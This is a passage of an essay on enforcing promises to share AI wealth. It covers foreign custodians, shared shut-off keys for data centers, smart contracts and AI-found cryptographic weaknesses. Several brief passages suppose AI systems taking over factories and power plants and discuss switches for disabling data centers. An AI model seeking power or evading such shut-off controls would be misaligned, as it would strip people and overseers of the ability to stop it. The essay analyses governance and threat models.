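But a custodian could also freeze the assets of a fund set up for the beneficiaries. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the United States froze it. In 2022 President Biden set aside half for the Afghan people and left the rest frozen while families of victims of the September 11 attacks sued for it. A judge ruled against the families in 2023. The half meant for Afghans went into a fund in Switzerland, which had grown to almost $4 billion by early 2025 but had paid out nothing for their benefit. Foreign custody kept the money from the Taliban, which may well have been right, but one of the world's poorest populations went without it.

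The Bank of England held about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold, then worth nearly $2 billion, and didn't return it when President Nicolás Maduro's government asked. In 2019 Britain recognized Juan Guaidó, an opposition leader, as interim president. Each man appointed a central bank board, and both boards claimed the gold. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that English courts must accept the British government's view of who was president, and Maduro's board lost in the High Court the next year, although Guaidó never controlled the country. If a coup or a disputed election left an AI fund with two rival boards, the custodian's government could also have to choose between them.

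Central banks have responded to these cases cautiously. They bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade, and India brought roughly 100 tonnes home from Britain in 2024. In a 2023 survey by the investment firm Invesco, 68% of central banks said they kept gold at home, up from 50% in 2020. But central banks still hold roughly three-quarters of their foreign currency in dollars and euros. Euroclear's clients have not left en masse either. The whole Euroclear group held more than €45 trillion in June 2026, up from about €43 trillion six months earlier, though part of the increase probably came from rising prices.

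The economists Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found that central banks hold a larger share of their reserves in gold when the main reserve-currency countries impose sanctions on them. They also found some evidence that joint sanctions have a bigger effect than sanctions by one country alone. A state at odds only with Washington can move into euros, but one that faces a whole coalition may have no safer option than gold in its own vault. Owners of AI shares can't protect themselves this way, because a share exists only in the company's register.

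### Five custodians instead of one

The Kenyan fund could divide its shares equally among custodians in five countries. Suppose each has a 10% chance of seizing what it holds, and that these risks are independent. The expected loss is still 10% of the fund, but the chance of losing everything falls from one in ten to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000:

| Part of the fund lost | One custodian | Five independent custodians |
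|---|---:|---:|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| One fifth | 0% | 33% |
| Two fifths | 0% | 7% |
| Three or four fifths | 0% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 10% | 0.001% |

The fund is now much more likely to lose some of its assets. Beneficiaries who depend on its payments should still prefer this arrangement, because they could cope with a one-fifth cut far more easily than with losing them all.

Almost all of this benefit disappears if one power can press all five custodians at once. Let *q* be the chance that this happens, and let *r* be the separate risk at each custodian if it doesn't. The chance of losing everything is

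*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*⁵.

Suppose *q* is 5%. To keep the total risk at each custodian at 10%, *r* must be about 5.3%. The fund then has a 5% chance of losing everything, 5,000 times as high as before. With 50 custodians the chance would still be 5%, because a single event could hit them all, just as one conqueror could take any number of small waqfs.

Russia had spread its reserves across several currencies and countries, but the governments behind the dollar, euro, pound and yen all joined the freeze. A single government can also pressure foreign banks. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the American financial system on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A custodian in Zurich or Singapore that needs dollars would find it very hard to defy the American government, whatever the local courts decided.

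The fund should therefore choose custodians that depend on different powers, ideally rival ones, though this may mean accepting countries with weaker courts. If it used three custodians in rival blocs, each with an independent 20% risk of loss, its chance of losing everything would be 0.8% instead of 5%, but its expected loss would double to 20%. Which arrangement is better depends on whether the beneficiaries could cope with losing a third of the fund.

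AI could create new ways to put pressure on all five custodians at once. If they all ran their ledgers on our company's systems, the company might be able to pressure them by threatening to cut off service, or its systems might alter the records. A state with overwhelming power could also pressure custodians in rival blocs. Distributed custody works best against a change of government or regime in one custodian's country, because the other four would be unaffected.

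### If the home state cancels the shares

Even independent custodians would all depend on the same company register. If the United States passed a law canceling the shares that our company had given to foreigners, the five custodians would have records of shares that no longer existed under American law. The fund could ask for compensation, but collecting it would be as hard as collecting any other debt from a powerful state.

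If its shares were cancelled, the fund would keep whatever it had already bought with dividends and share sales. Suppose it starts with $100 billion of shares and sells half of its remaining shares each time the price doubles. Each sale raises $100 billion. By the time the price has risen a hundredfold, the fund has made six sales and moved $600 billion into investments that a cancellation wouldn't affect, leaving about $156 billion in shares. If it had never sold, it would have $10 trillion in shares and could lose all of it. Ignoring what the other investments earn, never selling would return more on average unless the chance of cancellation were above about 94%. But a fund that must guarantee people an income can't rely on that average.

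The fund could also own shares directly in the company's foreign subsidiaries. In 1981, as France prepared to nationalize the bank Paribas, friendly investors used a Geneva holding company to take control of the bank's Swiss subsidiary, which kept the French state from taking it over. An AI company's foreign subsidiaries would be worth much less if they only sold access to systems running in the company's home country, because the parent company could cut them off. They would have more independent value if they owned data centers abroad with working copies of the AI systems and the home state could not shut them down.

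## Physical control over data centers and machines

A country that hosts an AI company's data center has leverage that a foreign shareholder lacks. The company's home state can cancel shares by changing a register, but it can't recover computers from another country without that country's help or the use of force. Several writers have therefore proposed that the people owed a share of AI's gains, or governments acting for them, keep the ability to withhold or disable machines that the stronger party needs. Workers have this kind of leverage when they can stop a factory by striking, without having to own it or win a lawsuit.

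Switching off a company's machines can protect a promise only by making default so expensive that the company would rather pay, because the shutdown itself doesn't provide any money to the people who are owed it.

### Data centers in other countries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants investors around the world to own shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. To protect them, he suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that a company spread a significant part of its data centers over several countries, as far as security allows. If the American government knew that seizing the company would leave important assets out of its reach, it might be less likely to try. If the government broke its word anyway, the host countries could, as a last resort, seize the data centers on their soil.

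A host could in principle keep the machines running and pass the income to the beneficiaries. But it would need working AI systems, engineers and spare parts, all of which the company could withhold. Without them, the host would have only aging computers to rent out, and the beneficiaries might receive very little.

The hosts might also look after only themselves. Suppose our company owes $100 billion a year to everyone on Earth, including $5 billion to the 400 million people in the five countries that host its data centers. The company could offer the five governments $10 billion a year to leave the data centers alone, stop paying everyone else, and save $90 billion. A treaty could oblige the hosts to act when anyone goes unpaid, but they would still be tempted to take the money. It would be safer to give countries without data centers a say in whether to act.

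### A shut-off that several countries share

Bostrom describes a way for a group of countries to shut down data centers together. Each of *M* countries receives a cryptographic key for signing messages, which nobody can forge without the key. The data centers keep running only while they regularly receive signed messages from at least *N* countries, so stopping them requires *M* − *N* + 1 countries to withhold their messages. With nine countries and *N* = 4, that is six countries, or two-thirds. The scheme would also work on data centers inside the home country, where no foreign host could seize them.

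The choice of *N* involves a trade-off. Suppose each of the nine countries has a 5% chance in any year of withholding its message for a bad reason, such as blackmail. If the company really defaults, each has a 70% chance of withholding it, because the company may have bribed or frightened the others. If the countries act independently, the results are:

| Countries needed to stop the machines | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown after a real default |
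|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| 6 | About 1 in a million | 73% |

A threshold of three looks best here. It also makes stolen keys less useful, because a thief would need seven keys rather than four to keep the machines running. But like the custodians in different countries, the nine key holders protect the beneficiaries much less if one power can pressure them all.

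### Switches for citizens

In the most extreme scheme Trammell and Ho consider, the state gives each citizen some valuable equipment or buildings, fitted with a device that lets the citizen redirect, shut down or even destroy them. They suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have grown after the Industrial Revolution partly because cities and literacy made it easier for workers to organize strikes. Once robots do all the work, citizens could shut down their equipment and buildings instead of going on strike.

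A company would find it much harder to bribe millions of owners than nine governments. But owners who switched off their machines would lose the income from them, while everyone would share the benefit of a successful protest. Unions deal with this problem by paying strikers and pressuring those who keep working, and the owners would probably need similar organizations.

Trammell and Ho note that the state might be able to install the switches more cheaply than millions of small owners could. The owners would then have to trust the state not to keep a way to override the switches. Criminals could also steal access to the switches or threaten people into using them. Trammell and Ho present the scheme mainly as an illustration, and warn that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if done badly.

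### Rivals that can disable each other's machines

The most detailed plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends a deal between the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explains how each country could disable the data centers that the other built after the deal.

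One method is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Because officials may suspect a hidden way around this requirement, Kokotajlo also proposes that the United States build its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and that China build its own in Canada. He expects the staff at an American site in Mongolia would destroy the chips if Chinese troops came to seize them. The United States would lose the machines either way, but with less risk of a world war than if China fired missiles at data centers near Washington.

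Plan A is mainly meant to prevent a race to superintelligence, but it also includes a promise to share the gains of AI. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains that other countries would follow its rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. He calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, since no other country can do much with AI. Most of those countries would therefore have little leverage if the payments stopped.

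Kokotajlo thinks a host country such as Mongolia might bargain for part ownership of the data centers and the ability to see what happens inside them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats such countries as merely convenient locations, when host governments and chip-making countries would all demand concessions. Those demands would make the deal harder to reach, but any concessions the countries win would be a form of benefit sharing. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the interview, the people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

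Countries could also threaten each other's machines without a deal. Forethought points to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea Hendrycks and others developed in 2025. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would face sabotage from its rivals, ranging from covert interference to attacks on data centers. This might discourage a state from seeking overwhelming power, but it doesn't help countries that can't carry out such attacks. Rivals that can would be unlikely to risk war over payments owed to someone else.

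### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Kokotajlo wants destruction to hurt both sides so badly that neither would threaten it over a tariff. That may be sensible for preventing a catastrophe, but it makes his scheme a poor way to collect a debt. An unpaid $100 billion looks more like a trade dispute than a threat to national survival. A shut-off meant to enforce payments would have to work in small steps, perhaps disabling 1% of the machines for each month a payment was late.

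Under Kokotajlo's plan, a country might not punish another for cheating, even when survival is at stake. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan with nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from attacking, and the same fear could keep a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy the punishing country's data centers in return.

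By the plan's own figures, the United States would have 35% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2040 and China 20%. Each side would also keep its machines from before the deal in storage, beyond the other's reach. The United States has 80% of these older machines and China 8%. If the two sides destroyed everything newer, America's computing capacity would go from less than twice China's to ten times China's.

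Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb the data centers if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but nobody could stop the attack if the systems were wrong.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, while experts might disagree about whether a particular piece of AI research was dangerous. A missed payment is much easier to recognize than dangerous research, but the parties could still argue over the company's accounts, so an arbitrator should rule before anyone switches off any machines.

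The critique also warns that a country could use its power over a rival's machines for unrelated purposes. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both sides' machines. A host country could also demand twice its promised share. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure for settling disputes, and that even their loose arrangement would be better than none.

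### How long the leverage lasts

Suppose our company earns $1 trillion a year, has 40% of its computing capacity abroad, and needs all its capacity but has no profitable use for more. It stops paying its $100 billion a year, and the hosts switch off the machines. The company then replaces them at home at a steady pace over two years. During that time it is short of 20% of its capacity on average, so if profits fall in proportion, it loses

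0.2 × 2 × $1 trillion = $400 billion.

That is only four years of promised payments. Leaving aside interest and the cost of construction, the company would be better off from the fifth year onward.

It could do even better by building the replacements before it defaults. If it has been building for *t* years when the hosts switch off their machines, it is short of 40% − 20% × *t* of its capacity, and needs another 2 − *t* years to catch up. Its loss is then

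$100 billion × (2 − *t*)².

| Years of building before the default | Lost profits | Equivalent in promised payments |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | $400 billion | 4 years |
| 0.5 | $225 billion | 2 years 3 months |
| 1 | $100 billion | 1 year |
| 1.5 | $25 billion | 3 months |
| 2 | $0 | None |

So the leverage lasts at most two years after the company starts building, and three-quarters of it is gone after one.

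The beneficiaries would probably notice this in advance. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing capacity useful for AI progress is in large data centers, which are hard to hide. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses the project's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's capacity before a deal. A hidden reserve of that size wouldn't replace 40%. The promise could therefore limit how much the company may build at home and treat any excess as a breach while a shutdown would still be costly to the company. But the key holders would then have to switch off machines while the company was still paying, which they might be reluctant to do.

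Two years may also be too generous. 80,000 Hours cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If the company's remaining 60% grew that fast, the company would regain its old capacity in about five months. If it expanded only at home while it was still paying, the foreign share would fall from 40% to 20% in seven months and to under 4% in two years. To keep their share, the hosts would also need a right to 40% of new capacity.

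A company would have commercial reasons to resist this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data center over $500 million during its life, or more than 5% of its value. It ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive countries for data centers, largely because major projects move fastest there. An American company would therefore lose money by building in slower countries. It could also replace seized machines at home relatively quickly.

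Countries that supply chips or chip-making equipment could slow the rebuilding by refusing to sell to a company that had defaulted. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and Alexander notes that some are in Taiwan, the United States and China. An American company could still buy from the American ones. Davidson argues that destroying data centers achieves little unless the chip factories are destroyed too, and eventually the robots that could rebuild the factories. Plan A would put all of these where a rival could destroy them, so carrying out the threat could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

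### When better software needs fewer machines

Better algorithms could weaken the leverage that comes from controlling data centers, even if no one builds new ones. Alexander expects that AI systems that now need a city-sized data center may one day need only a university laboratory's hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's forum post thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, control over large data centers would also slow the discovery of algorithms that might make them unnecessary.

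The effect of better software on our company depends on what the company wants. If the software let it do all its current work on half its machines, and it had no use for extra capacity, it could lose the 40% abroad without losing any profit. If it could always earn more by running more AI systems, the foreign machines would stay valuable no matter how efficient they became. A state seeking military dominance may need only enough capacity to defeat its rivals, so it might give up the rest.

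Davidson would rather start by banning new data centers and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. He worries mainly about building up computing capacity while holding back software. Plan A would allow capacity to grow about a hundredfold by 2033, which he calculates would make a runaway improvement in AI 25 times faster if the deal then collapsed. A ban on construction would also make hostage machines harder to replace. But better software would reduce the number of machines the company needed, and Kokotajlo points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

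### Disabling the switch or striking first

A party that plans to break its promise could also undermine enforcement. Davidson worries that a country might secretly disable the shut-off in its chips, or fly in troops to defend its data centers before its rival could reach them. He suggests keeping each country's military away from the sites that host its machines. Inspectors could check the chips, but they would have to keep checking as new chips replaced old ones.

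Davidson's concern is that a country might gain a decisive lead within days. Enforcing a promise to pay is less urgent, since a fund could wait a month for an overdue payment without losing much. But it should not wait years for a final court ruling, as the Yukos shareholders did, because the company could use that time to replace the machines.

Against a state with overwhelming power, the best hope for the data centers' hosts would be to destroy the machines before the state captured them. But a state that powerful could probably withstand the loss or deter the hosts from destroying them. AI systems that had taken power could do the same if they controlled enough factories and power plants elsewhere. The beneficiaries would have to use their leverage earlier, while the stronger party still needed the machines they could shut down, to keep it from becoming independent of them.

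## Smart contracts and blockchain tokens

Shutting down a company's machines punishes it for breaking a promise but doesn't pay anyone. A smart contract could make the payments automatically. It is a program on a blockchain that moves digital assets when set conditions are met. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) says that nobody can change such a program once it is running, which makes it a commitment as strong as the network's cryptography, but in practice people have found several ways to intervene.

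### How the payments would work

A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers. On Ethereum, the most widely used blockchain for smart contracts, computers known as validators check new transactions and add them to the ledger in batches called blocks. Each validator's owner puts down a deposit, or stake, and can lose it for signing two conflicting versions of the ledger.

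Every account has a private key, a secret number that the owner uses to sign transactions, and a public key, which others can use to check those signatures. Validators reject a transaction without a valid signature. Anyone who steals a private key can therefore spend the account's money, and an owner who loses the key usually loses the money too.

A contract to share a tenth of our AI company's profits might work like this:

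1. The company deposits money in the contract.
2. A reporting service, known as an oracle, sends the contract the year's profit.
3. The contract checks whether the deposit is at least a tenth of that profit.
4. The contract divides the deposit equally among the registered accounts, whose owners sign a request to collect their part.

The code can guarantee only the last two steps. It can't take money from the company's bank account, so if the company earns $1 trillion and deposits nothing, the contract has nothing to divide. The company could lock up collateral in advance for the contract to pay out after a default, but like a deposit held abroad, the collateral would have to be enormous to deter a default.

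The second step depends on the oracle. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that smart contracts can't be used without a reliable digital connection to the facts they depend on. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg exploited this dependence at Mango Markets, a lending service run by smart contracts. He drove up the price of a thinly traded token, the oracle correctly reported the higher price, and he borrowed about $110 million against it. Similarly, an AI company could understate its profit, and an honest oracle would pass on the false figure. Taking the middle answer from five oracles would protect against a dishonest oracle, but not against false accounts.

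Paying all eight billion people on Earth would also take about two and a half years at 100 payments a second. The contract would probably have to run on one of the faster, cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, where a small group often has the power to change the rules.

### Tokens that stand for something else

Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's own currency, exist only on their blockchains. Other tokens stand for assets held elsewhere, so their owners depend on people as well as code:

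| Token | What it gives its owner | Who can take away its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ether or bitcoin | An entry on the blockchain | Validators or miners acting together, or buyers who lose interest |
| Stablecoin | A claim on dollars held by the issuer | The issuer, its banks and their governments |
| Share token | A claim linked to a company's shares | The issuer, the company and its home state |

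In June 2025 the brokerage Robinhood offered European customers tokens linked to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the tokens were not equity and that any transfer of its equity needed its approval. Robinhood said the tokens gave customers indirect exposure through a separate investment vehicle. Some places, including Delaware, let a company keep its official share register on a blockchain, which would remove the middleman. But a legislature could still cancel the shares or recognize a different register.

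Stablecoins look more suitable for regular payments, because the issuer promises to exchange each one for a dollar. That promise depends on the ordinary custodians that hold the issuer's reserves. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle. USDC fell below 90 cents and recovered after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

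Issuers can also freeze stablecoins in any account. In November 2023 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million that American investigators had linked to a human trafficking ring in Southeast Asia. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. An American government that wanted to stop our company's payments to foreigners might only need to send the issuer an order.

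### Rewriting the ledger

Ether has no issuer, but the people who run the network can still agree to move it. In 2016 investors put about $150 million of ether into The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The contract sent out money before updating the account's balance, so the same money could be withdrawn repeatedly. On June 17 an attacker used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million.

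The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether locked for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% favored a rescue, although holders of only about 5% of all ether took part. On July 20 most of the network switched to new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. This change, called a fork, split the network in two because a minority kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

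Validators on a newer blockchain, Sui, acted much faster. On May 22, 2025, attackers took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the network. They moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from the attackers' accounts, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with slightly over a third of it can block one.

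Validators with 90.9% of the stake then voted to take the remaining $162 million out of the attackers' accounts, according to Sui Foundation's *Cetus incident response onchain community vote*. The money went to an account controlled jointly by Cetus, the foundation and a security company. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares this with the rescue of The DAO, but Sui's vote was over within a week of the theft.

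Both networks used their power to return stolen money. An AI company's payments would be harder to portray as theft, and most users would probably want to leave them alone. But validators are businesses, and a government could order those in its territory to ignore a contract.

### Keys that can change the code

A smart contract's developers can also give someone an upgrade key, which lets the holder replace the code. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and moved some of it to Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council can change the network's core contracts immediately.

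Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved 30,766 ether to a frozen address without the thief's private key. The council added a function that could send a transaction as if the thief had signed it, used it to make the transfer, and then restored the old code. The ether was worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

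Nine members voted in favor, after what one of them called "countless hours of technical, practical, ethical, and political debate", according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*. With one fewer vote, the transfer would have failed. Someone replying to the council's announcement noted that the council could use the same power for purposes other than recovering stolen money. If our company's contract ran on such a network, the company could take back its deposit by persuading or frightening only nine people.

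A contract without an upgrade key avoids this danger, but then nobody can repair a flaw like the one in The DAO. A compromise is to delay every change by, say, 30 days so that people can withdraw their money first. The delay protects payments already due to them, but not the payments they expect next year.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash was a test of what a government can do about code that nobody can change. It is a set of smart contracts that mix many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who sent what to whom. Its developers gave up the power to alter the main contracts in 2020. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury alleged that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder over $7 billion.

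The contracts' immutable code kept running, but Circle, which issues USDC, was still able to freeze about $75,000 of it held in the sanctioned accounts.

Many of the services that assemble Ethereum's blocks also began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. In late November 2022 nearly four-fifths of blocks came through such services. If a fraction *f* of blocks leave out a transaction at random, it waits an average of

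1 / (1 − *f*)

blocks. With *f* = 0.79 and a new block every 12 seconds, that is about 57 seconds. Even if 99% of blocks left it out, the average wait would be only 20 minutes. So a government can't stop a payment just by persuading most validators to ignore it. It would need a large majority that also rejected other validators' blocks if they contained the payment.

Users of Tornado Cash sued, and on November 26, 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in their favor in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' property, but the court held that immutable smart contracts are not property under that law (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The court reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody, not even the creators, can own or control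 this code (600 Camp, *What is “property”?*, 2024). The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling is encouraging for a contract that shares AI profits, but it interprets a law that Congress could change. It also didn't protect the people who wrote the code. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison in May 2024 for laundering $1.2 billion, Unlock Blockchain reports. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on the two more serious charges. A government that can't stop a payment contract might still deter anyone from maintaining the website where people claim their money.

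### World's token for everyone

A smart contract pays accounts, and one person can open many of them, so paying everyone equally requires some way to tell people apart. World, formerly Worldcoin, tries to do this with a device called the Orb, which scans a person's irises to check that they haven't signed up before. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. World gives verified people in many countries its own token, WLD, and its founders have suggested that the system might one day distribute an income funded by AI.

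In 2021 the project expected to sign up a billion people by 2023, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. By July 2026 more than 39 million had joined and an Orb had verified more than 18 million, about one person in 450 worldwide, according to a company announcement carried by AAP. Far fewer may still hold the token, since people can sell it.

The token also gives its holders no share of any AI company's profits. World's rules limit the supply to 10 billion tokens for the first 15 years and reserve 75% for its users and community. At July's price of $0.36, that portion would be worth $2.7 billion, or about 34 cents for each person on Earth. The company that made the announcement owned about 302 million tokens, 3% of the maximum supply.

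The World Foundation, a Cayman Islands organization without members or shareholders, oversees the project. The project's white paper anticipates giving verified people a vote, but the foundation's directors have been able to make important decisions without a vote, such as how many tokens a new user receives. After 15 years, World's governance may also increase the token supply by up to 1.5% a year. Analysts quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) called the program "problematic on many levels", citing its security and governance.

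Governments have shown that they can shut people out of such a scheme without touching the blockchain. World stopped operating in Spain and Portugal in March 2024 and in Hong Kong that May, and Kenyan authorities investigated it but later dropped the case, according to GZERO Media's *What’s up with Worldcoin?*. In May 2025, a Kenyan court still ordered World to delete people's biometric data. By June, World also faced investigations in Germany and Argentina, Fortune (2025) reported. The company says it doesn't store personal or biometric data.

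Brazil's decision poses the most difficulty for a promise to pay everyone. In January 2025 its data protection authority banned World from paying people for iris scans, because the money might stop them from consenting freely. A payment may influence poorer people more, so this objection is strongest for the people a benefit-sharing scheme would help most. A fund could avoid this objection by accepting ordinary identity documents, but it would then depend on the governments that issue them.

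### How cryptography ages

A contract meant to pay people for 50 years would probably outlive the cryptography that protects it. The American government adopted the DES cipher in 1977, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days. SHA-1, which produces digital fingerprints of files, appeared in 1995, and in 2017 researchers created two different files with the same fingerprint.

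Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher. The attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

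No blockchain depended on HAWK, because nobody had deployed it. The attack doesn't work on the related Falcon scheme, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The blockchain Algorand already uses Falcon to certify its history. But the same post warns that public-key cryptography, including signatures, relies on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied for anyone to be certain they are hard.

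A more serious warning came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They didn't say which algorithms were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, says it was briefed. He advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common system, is affected.

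If they are right, most cryptocurrency is at risk. Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions both use a 256-bit curve called secp256k1, and Ethereum's validators sign their votes with BLS signatures, which also use elliptic curves. Solana uses Ed25519, one of the systems that Valsorda names. The known results compare as follows:

| Result from 2026 | Blockchain signatures it affects |
|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | None in use |
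| Anthropic's later papers on lattices, a branch of mathematics behind many quantum-resistant schemes | Not those of Bitcoin or Ethereum, but possibly confidence in some replacements |
| Weaknesses disclosed in December | Possibly secp256k1, Ed25519 and BLS; the companies have not said |

According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026), Drake thinks current elliptic curves provide about 128 bits of security. He thinks a state might manage an 80-bit attack, and a large cluster of graphics processors could manage one of about 60 bits. An attack that halved the security of secp256k1, as the July attack halved HAWK's, would leave 64 bits.

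People could lose money before anyone carries out an attack. Bitcoin fell more than 10%, to under $51,000, the day after the American government's warning, according to *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026). A promise to pay a fixed amount of bitcoin would have lost the same share of its value.

Networks can replace their signature schemes, and newer schemes based on hash functions avoid elliptic curves. Stone reports in *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning* (2026) that Solana and Zcash are speeding up their changes. Ethereum's upgrades were due in mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026). Drake estimates that freely available AI models are about nine months behind the leading labs' unreleased ones. If so, outsiders could rediscover the December weaknesses during 2027,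 before Ethereum is ready.

The change is hardest for people who don't pay attention. About 6.26 million bitcoins, 31% of the supply, sit at addresses whose public keys are already visible, according to *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026). A thief who broke secp256k1 could work out the private keys to those addresses. In July 2025 some Bitcoin developers proposed making coins unspendable if their owners don't move them to safer addresses in time. If a scheme paid eight billion people $12 each, a huge number of them would probably miss such a deadline, and the network would have to choose between freezing their money and letting thieves take it.

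A network that can replace its cryptography can also rewrite its other rules. So a contract can't be both completely unchangeable and safe for 50 years, unless its designers happen to choose cryptography that lasts.

AI companies would also be among the first to know when the cryptography fails. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that two labs and the officials they consult are becoming the only ones with this knowledge. Both companies reported the weaknesses promptly and say they have restricted access to them. But a company that wanted to escape its promise could keep the next discovery secret and use it to forge the oracle's signature.

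### If one party controls the network

A rich company could also try to buy control of the validators. In 2025 about 35 million ether were on deposit with Ethereum's validators. At April 2026's price of about $2,300, two-thirds of that would cost $54 billion, roughly half of what our company would owe in a year once its profits reached $1 trillion. The real cost would be higher, because buying that much ether would push the price up, perhaps several times over. The company could then block every payment from the contract, though it still couldn't forge other people's signatures.

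Other users could respond with a fork, as they did after the theft from The DAO, and cancel the company's stake on their copy of the ledger. That would rescue a fund held in ether if buyers preferred the new copy. It might not rescue a fund held in stablecoins, because the issuer has only one set of dollars and must decide which copy to honor. Circle faced this choice in 2022, when Ethereum changed its method for choosing who adds blocks and some miners planned to keep running the old system. Circle announced that it would recognize USDC only on the new version.

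A smart contract is therefore most useful for sharing out money that the company has already given up. New managers couldn't stop it or favor their friends, and a coup in one country would affect only the validators and claimants there. The beneficiaries also wouldn't need a court to order each payment. But a contract can't collect next year's profits from a company that has become more powerful than its government. Even *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes commitments that AI agents cannot break, relies in one example on an outside payment service to enforce its own limits.

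A state with overwhelming power, or AI systems that had taken over, could cut the validators' internet connections or seize their machines. Copies of the ledger, with its proof of what everyone was owed, might survive on computers elsewhere. But people also need someone to accept their tokens for food or housing, and whoever controlled the economy could forbid that without tampering with the code.

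## Giving the powerful a stake in keeping the rules

Whoever controls an economy could make tokens, shares or any other claim worthless, but may not do so if they would lose more than they gained. Some proposals therefore try to make the powerful depend on the same rules that protect everyone else.

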